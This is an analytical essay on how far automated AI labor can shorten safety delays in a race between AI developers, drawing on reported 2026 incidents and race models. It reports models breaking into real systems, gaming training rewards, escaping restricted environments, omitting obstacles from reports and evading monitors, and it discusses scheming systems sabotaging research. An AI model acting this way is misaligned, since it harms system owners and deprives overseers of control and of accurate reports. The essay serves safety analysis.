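AI labor already makes searching for failures much faster. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model thought and did) and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, it found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. At five minutes per transcript, that review would have taken one person nearly 400 working years.

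Yet the incidents had gone unnoticed for months. The fourth dated from January, and the earliest of the other three from April. Rep. Casar's office points out in a congressional letter to Anthropic that the company began looking only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic could have run the same search in May if it had known what to look for. Before the incidents, it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the target was real and had no permitted solution. AI agents could propose many more unusual tests like this, which would probably shorten the time it takes to find such failures. But a failure that no person or agent has imagined may have to happen before anyone looks for it.

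More labor shortens the design of a fix more than any other step, but designing one depends on understanding the failure. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept explaining away evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic searched its training data and its models back to the Claude 4 series for the source of this behavior. It found no single cause, but adding more alignment tasks to training made such reasoning rarer.

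Training takes time because each update starts from the model the previous update produced. A developer can shorten a run somewhat by adding chips, but not by adding researchers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from February, when Claude Mythos Preview had begun to game its rewards during training. It addressed notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that never mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a version from before the behavior appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the tasks. Even if agents could have rewritten those tasks instantly, making up the lost training would still have taken three days. A developer also can't learn whether a repair survives the long training that follows it without doing that training.

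Safety work also takes longer when chips are scarce. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run them. On a fixed number of chips, work that would take ten days without monitoring therefore takes about twelve.

An evaluation can't finish before the model finishes its task. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. With enough chips, a developer can run thousands of such tests side by side, but it must still wait more than a day for the longest. Tests will take longer as models take on longer tasks. When each repair reveals the next fault, developers must also alternate between testing and repairing. Ten rounds of a day and a half each take 15 days, even if designing each repair takes no time.

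Then people have to check the results. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing practice tasks for its models faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training too long.

Faster automation can make this kind of wait longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that monitors flag 120 tasks a day and reviewers can settle 100. After 30 days, 600 tasks are waiting, and a new one waits six days. If AI labor doubles the number of flagged tasks and the reviewers work no faster, the backlog after 30 days is 4,200 tasks and the wait is six weeks. A developer could let AI systems settle the easy cases, but it would be relying on them to recognise which cases are easy.

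Outside review also takes calendar time. Anthropic's agreement with METR, the organisation investigating the four incidents, initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR's staff can use AI agents to read transcripts, but they also want to interview Anthropic's employees and reach a judgment they are willing to defend.

Finally, the developer has to watch the system in use, because some failures are too rare to appear in tests. If a failure happens once in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. At 10,000 tasks a day, that takes a month. With enough chips, simulated users could supply the tasks sooner, but the failure will appear only if the simulation is realistic enough to provoke it. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes a realistic simulation harder to build. *GPT-6 Astra System Card*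 (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Automation helps much more once a failure has begun. OpenAI aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. For the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. But OpenAI acknowledges in its report on a July attack by its own agents that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

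### Checking research that has no clear test

Human checking may be the hardest of these delays to remove. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how developers could fail to automate this research even when their AI systems can do it. He shares Leike's aim of first building a trustworthy AI that does the research about as well as the best humans.

Developers might lack the examples and expert feedback needed to train AI systems to do alignment research, because the field is young. They might not do the tedious engineering that automating any particular job requires. The AI systems might be scheming (secretly pursuing power) and might sabotage their research or withhold their best ideas. People might be unable to tell good research from bad. Or developers might build good automated researchers but give them too little time, computing power or staff.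 Carlsmith says developers just have to put in the work and make the time to fix these shortages, so he still considers it extremely important to hold back capabilities.

Carlsmith gives most attention to the problem of evaluation. Even a system that isn't scheming can flatter its evaluators' biases, cheat on a test, or produce work they don't know how to judge. How serious this is depends on how people check the work. Sometimes they only need to see whether a number has improved. In most experimental science, they ask how to explain a result and which new experiment would test the explanation, and scientists have a good record of settling such questions. But people can evaluate what he calls conceptual research only by thinking about it. He compares it to philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where progress towards agreement has been much less clear.

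How hard a result is to check affects both how long the research takes and how far anyone can trust it. An agent repairing a known fault soon gets a score, but testing an explanation of why models deceive people may take several rounds of experiments. Experts who disagree about whether the argument for a model's safety is sound may still disagree a year later, even if an AI system wrote the argument in a minute.

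People might not have to check every result. A reader can judge a string theory textbook partly by who wrote and reviewed it. Similarly, developers could train an AI system on easy problems and test it on slightly harder ones whose answers they can still check. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't check. Carlsmith suggests that people could then let automated research run and intervene only when they noticed something wrong, which would remove much of the wait for reviewers. This wouldn't be safe with a scheming system, which might do honest work only where people could check it.

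Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluation, partly because capability research has similar problems. Models also cheat on the coding tasks that capability research depends on, so companies have a commercial reason to find solutions. If poor evaluation slowed both kinds of research equally, it wouldn't put a careful developer further behind. But Carlsmith notes that capability researchers can more often rely on a numerical measure and can usually repeat a failed training run. A developer that trusts a flawed argument for a model's safety may not be able to correct the mistake.

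He also expects automated researchers to improve the methods for evaluating their successors. Developers would first automate the experimental work, then use it to develop better ways of checking research, and then automate the conceptual work. The shared errors that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns of could pass from one stage to the next. Even if the plan works, it will take calendar time because its stages have to happen in order. Developers who start early will spend less of that time in the most dangerous part of the race.

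### How much faster labor shortens the whole delay

Suppose that making a system safe delays a developer by T days, and that a share p of the delay is labor. If labor becomes m times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the new delay is

T·(1 − p + p/m).

In an invented example, a developer faces a 100-day delay, made up of 70 days of labor and 30 days of waiting. If the labor becomes ten times as fast, it takes 7 days and the total falls to 37. Even free, instantaneous labor would leave the 30 days of waiting. The tenfold speedup therefore saves 63 days, and any further speedup can save at most 7 more.

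We can put these delays into Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between five teams, with k = 1 standing for the original 100 days. This assumes that a team loses position in proportion to its delay.

| Speed of labor | Delay | k | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 days | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Twice as fast | 65 days | 0.65 | 69% | 74% |
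| Ten times as fast | 37 days | 0.37 | 46% | 58% |
| Instantaneous | 30 days | 0.30 | 33% | 51% |

Making labor ten times as fast cuts the risk of disaster by 25 to 34 percentage points, which passes the risk test by a wide margin. But even if labor took no time, the chance of disaster would be at least one in three. These results depend heavily on how much of the delay is labor. If labor accounted for 90 of the 100 days, making it ten times as fast would cut the delay to 19 days, just short enough for teams that know nothing about capabilities to choose complete safety. If labor accounted for only 50 days, the delay would be 55 days and those teams would still face a 64 percent risk.

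Ten times as many agents won't necessarily do the work ten times as fast. A hundred agents can test a hundred ideas at once, but if each idea depends on the result of the last, only one agent can work at a time. The formula holds only if every part of the labor takes a tenth of the time.

A developer can also reduce the delay by doing some of the waiting while capability research continues, for example by testing an early version of a model while still training the final one. If 20 of the 30 days of waiting could overlap with capability research, labor at ten times the speed would leave a delay of 17 days. Teams that know nothing about capabilities would then choose complete safety, and the risk with public capabilities would be 34 percent. Without any overlap, even labor that took no time would help much less. But developers can't evaluate the final version of a model before it exists, and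 some of the most important tests may have to wait until then.

### When capability research speeds up too

The calculation so far assumes that a day of delay always means the same loss of progress. If agents also speed up capability research, each day of delay means a larger loss. At three times the original speed, a developer that waits 37 days gives up as much progress as it would have given up in 111 days before.

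Once capability research is more than about 2.7 times as fast (100 divided by 37), the 37-day delay gives up more progress than the original 100 days did. If safety labor took no time at all, 30 days of waiting would remain, and the break-even point would be about 3.3. No improvement in safety labor can raise it further. If agents made safety labor and capability research both ten times as fast, the delay would give up 370 days' worth of progress at the old speed.

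If the differences in capability between teams stayed the same size, k would then be 3.7 in the five-team race without information, and the risk would be 95 percent, even higher than at the start. If faster research also made those differences ten times larger, safety would again matter only 37 percent as much as it originally did, and the risk would be 46 percent. The risk therefore depends on how faster research changes the distance between a leader and its rivals.

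### How long a lead lasts

In this example, making safety labor ten times as fast cuts the delay from 100 days to 37, which changes who is ahead only if the developer's lead is between 37 and 100 days. A developer 60 days ahead of its nearest rival would stay 23 days ahead instead of losing its lead. With a two-week lead, it would fall behind even after the speedup, and with a year's lead, it would stay ahead without it.

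Faster capability research shortens a lead when rivals speed up at the same time. If both developers rent agents that triple their research speed, a 60-day lead shrinks to 20 days, and a 37-day delay would be enough to lose it. But if each developer uses its own models as agents, the rival gets agents of the same quality 60 days after the leader, follows the same path, and stays 60 days behind.

The largest American AI companies appear to have only short leads over one another. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of one another. Release dates are only a rough guide to these leads, because companies have stronger models they haven't released. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that the next models at OpenAI and Anthropic surpass every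 released system in mathematics, science and AI research. One company could therefore have a large lead that outsiders can't see.

If the real lead is a couple of weeks, even the 30 days that remain if labor is free are too long. But an outside rival would need an estimated year or so to catch up, so if the leading companies all waited together, they could take the full 100 days without any help from automation. Automation would then be useful mainly for getting more safety work done in the available time.

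A short delay also does less damage if the lab that finishes second doesn't lose everything. In Gan's simulation, waiting six weeks lowers a lab's chance of winning only from 33 to about 31 percent when it is level with two rivals.

### What developers delayed in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This incident and Anthropic's own break-ins led to an unusual number of delays over the following months.

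Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to slow a model's release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026, partly because of what might happen if one developer paused and others didn't.

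Several of the delays affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. Details of the summer's delays come from the companies' own accounts, including OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The main sources for the later delays are ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

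| Developer | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |
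| OpenAI | Its planned October release, GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with GPT-6.2 Astra released on November 17 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

These delays didn't all slow the same kind of progress. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities, so postponing it holds back every later stage. A company that cancels a release loses customers and revenue but can still use the model for its own research. According to Exame, Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't eliminate the risk. So delaying a release may do little to slow the race to build more capable AI or to reduce the dangers of internal use.

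### How much of the delay was labor?

Neither company has published a breakdown of the days, so nobody can calculate p for any of these delays. But both describe what they did with the time, and much of it was engineering. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then examined each type of work to decide whether it could safely resume. Staff isolated programs from one another, blocked routes to the internet and extended monitoring. OpenAI described the result as "great cost and delays to frontier research". AI systems that are good at engineering could probably have finished most of this work sooner.

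OpenAI's largest RL run also had to wait for evidence about how its models behaved. The company first did smaller training runs and evaluations, and more engineers couldn't have made a model learn faster in those runs. Some safety research had to wait too, although OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. A month's pause may therefore produce less than a month of safety research.

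The September pause is the clearest case of AI labor saving time. OpenAI paused training after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and in OpenAI's own services, and training resumed 11 days after the pause began. *Securing our frontier model training environment* says OpenAI used its strongest models for these attacks. Human security researchers might have needed much longer to find the same flaws.

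Confirming that a system is secure can take longer than fixing it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier that year. The reviewers found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22.

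Anthropic was short of people as well as time. In April, before the incidents came to light, it began a security effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its product teams stopped developing most new features, and most of the reassigned teams finished the work by early summer. Cheap automated labor would have helped a great deal here, because agents could have done the security work while the engineers continued with the products. Anthropic also froze changes to its RL tasks for about a month that spring while it rebuilt the system for checking them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use and required every repaired one to pass a new review. Agents could have made the repairs faster, but Anthropic still relied on people to decide the difficult cases.

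After the incidents, Anthropic built an automated monitor for its higher-risk RL tasks, and most RL training had resumed by the end of August. Some tasks stayed on hold until someone could review them by hand. The November delay again involves moving many staff. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. If agents could do those jobs, the delay might be shorter. But Amodei says that Anthropic will extend it if progress on security isn't good enough by January, so its length also depends on the results of that work.

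GPT-6.1 Astra shows why extra time doesn't guarantee a safer model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent than its predecessor but worse at staying within its authority and at telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after the announcement, about two and a half to seven weeks later than the planned October release.

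On most alignment evaluations, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of noticing it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since more capable models make the tests more misleading and the problem harder. The delay seems to have kept a worse model off the market, but OpenAI spent at least part of that time getting back to roughly the alignment scores it already had.

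### Did rivals gain?

Rivals appear to have gained a little at first. In September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its competitors' pace of releases, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative. The pauses may have contributed to OpenAI's lag, but so might slower development beforehand or the embarrassment of the Hugging Face attack. On September 28, the day OpenAI confirmed it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, as Lü Qian reports in *OpenAI Postpones New Model Release* (2026, in Chinese).

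Any advantage that rivals gained from OpenAI's delays seems to have been brief. OpenAI claimed in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This doesn't prove that the delays did OpenAI no harm, but the company clearly remained a leading competitor after several of them.

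The delays were also only partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training during the summer and used much of the computing power it took from Astra-class models to train other models. Anthropic's smaller research projects have continued during its pretraining delay, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all. Because both companies held back work in the same months, neither faced a rival advancing at full speed throughout. Their experience is therefore little evidence of what would happen to a company that stopped completely while its closest competitors continued.
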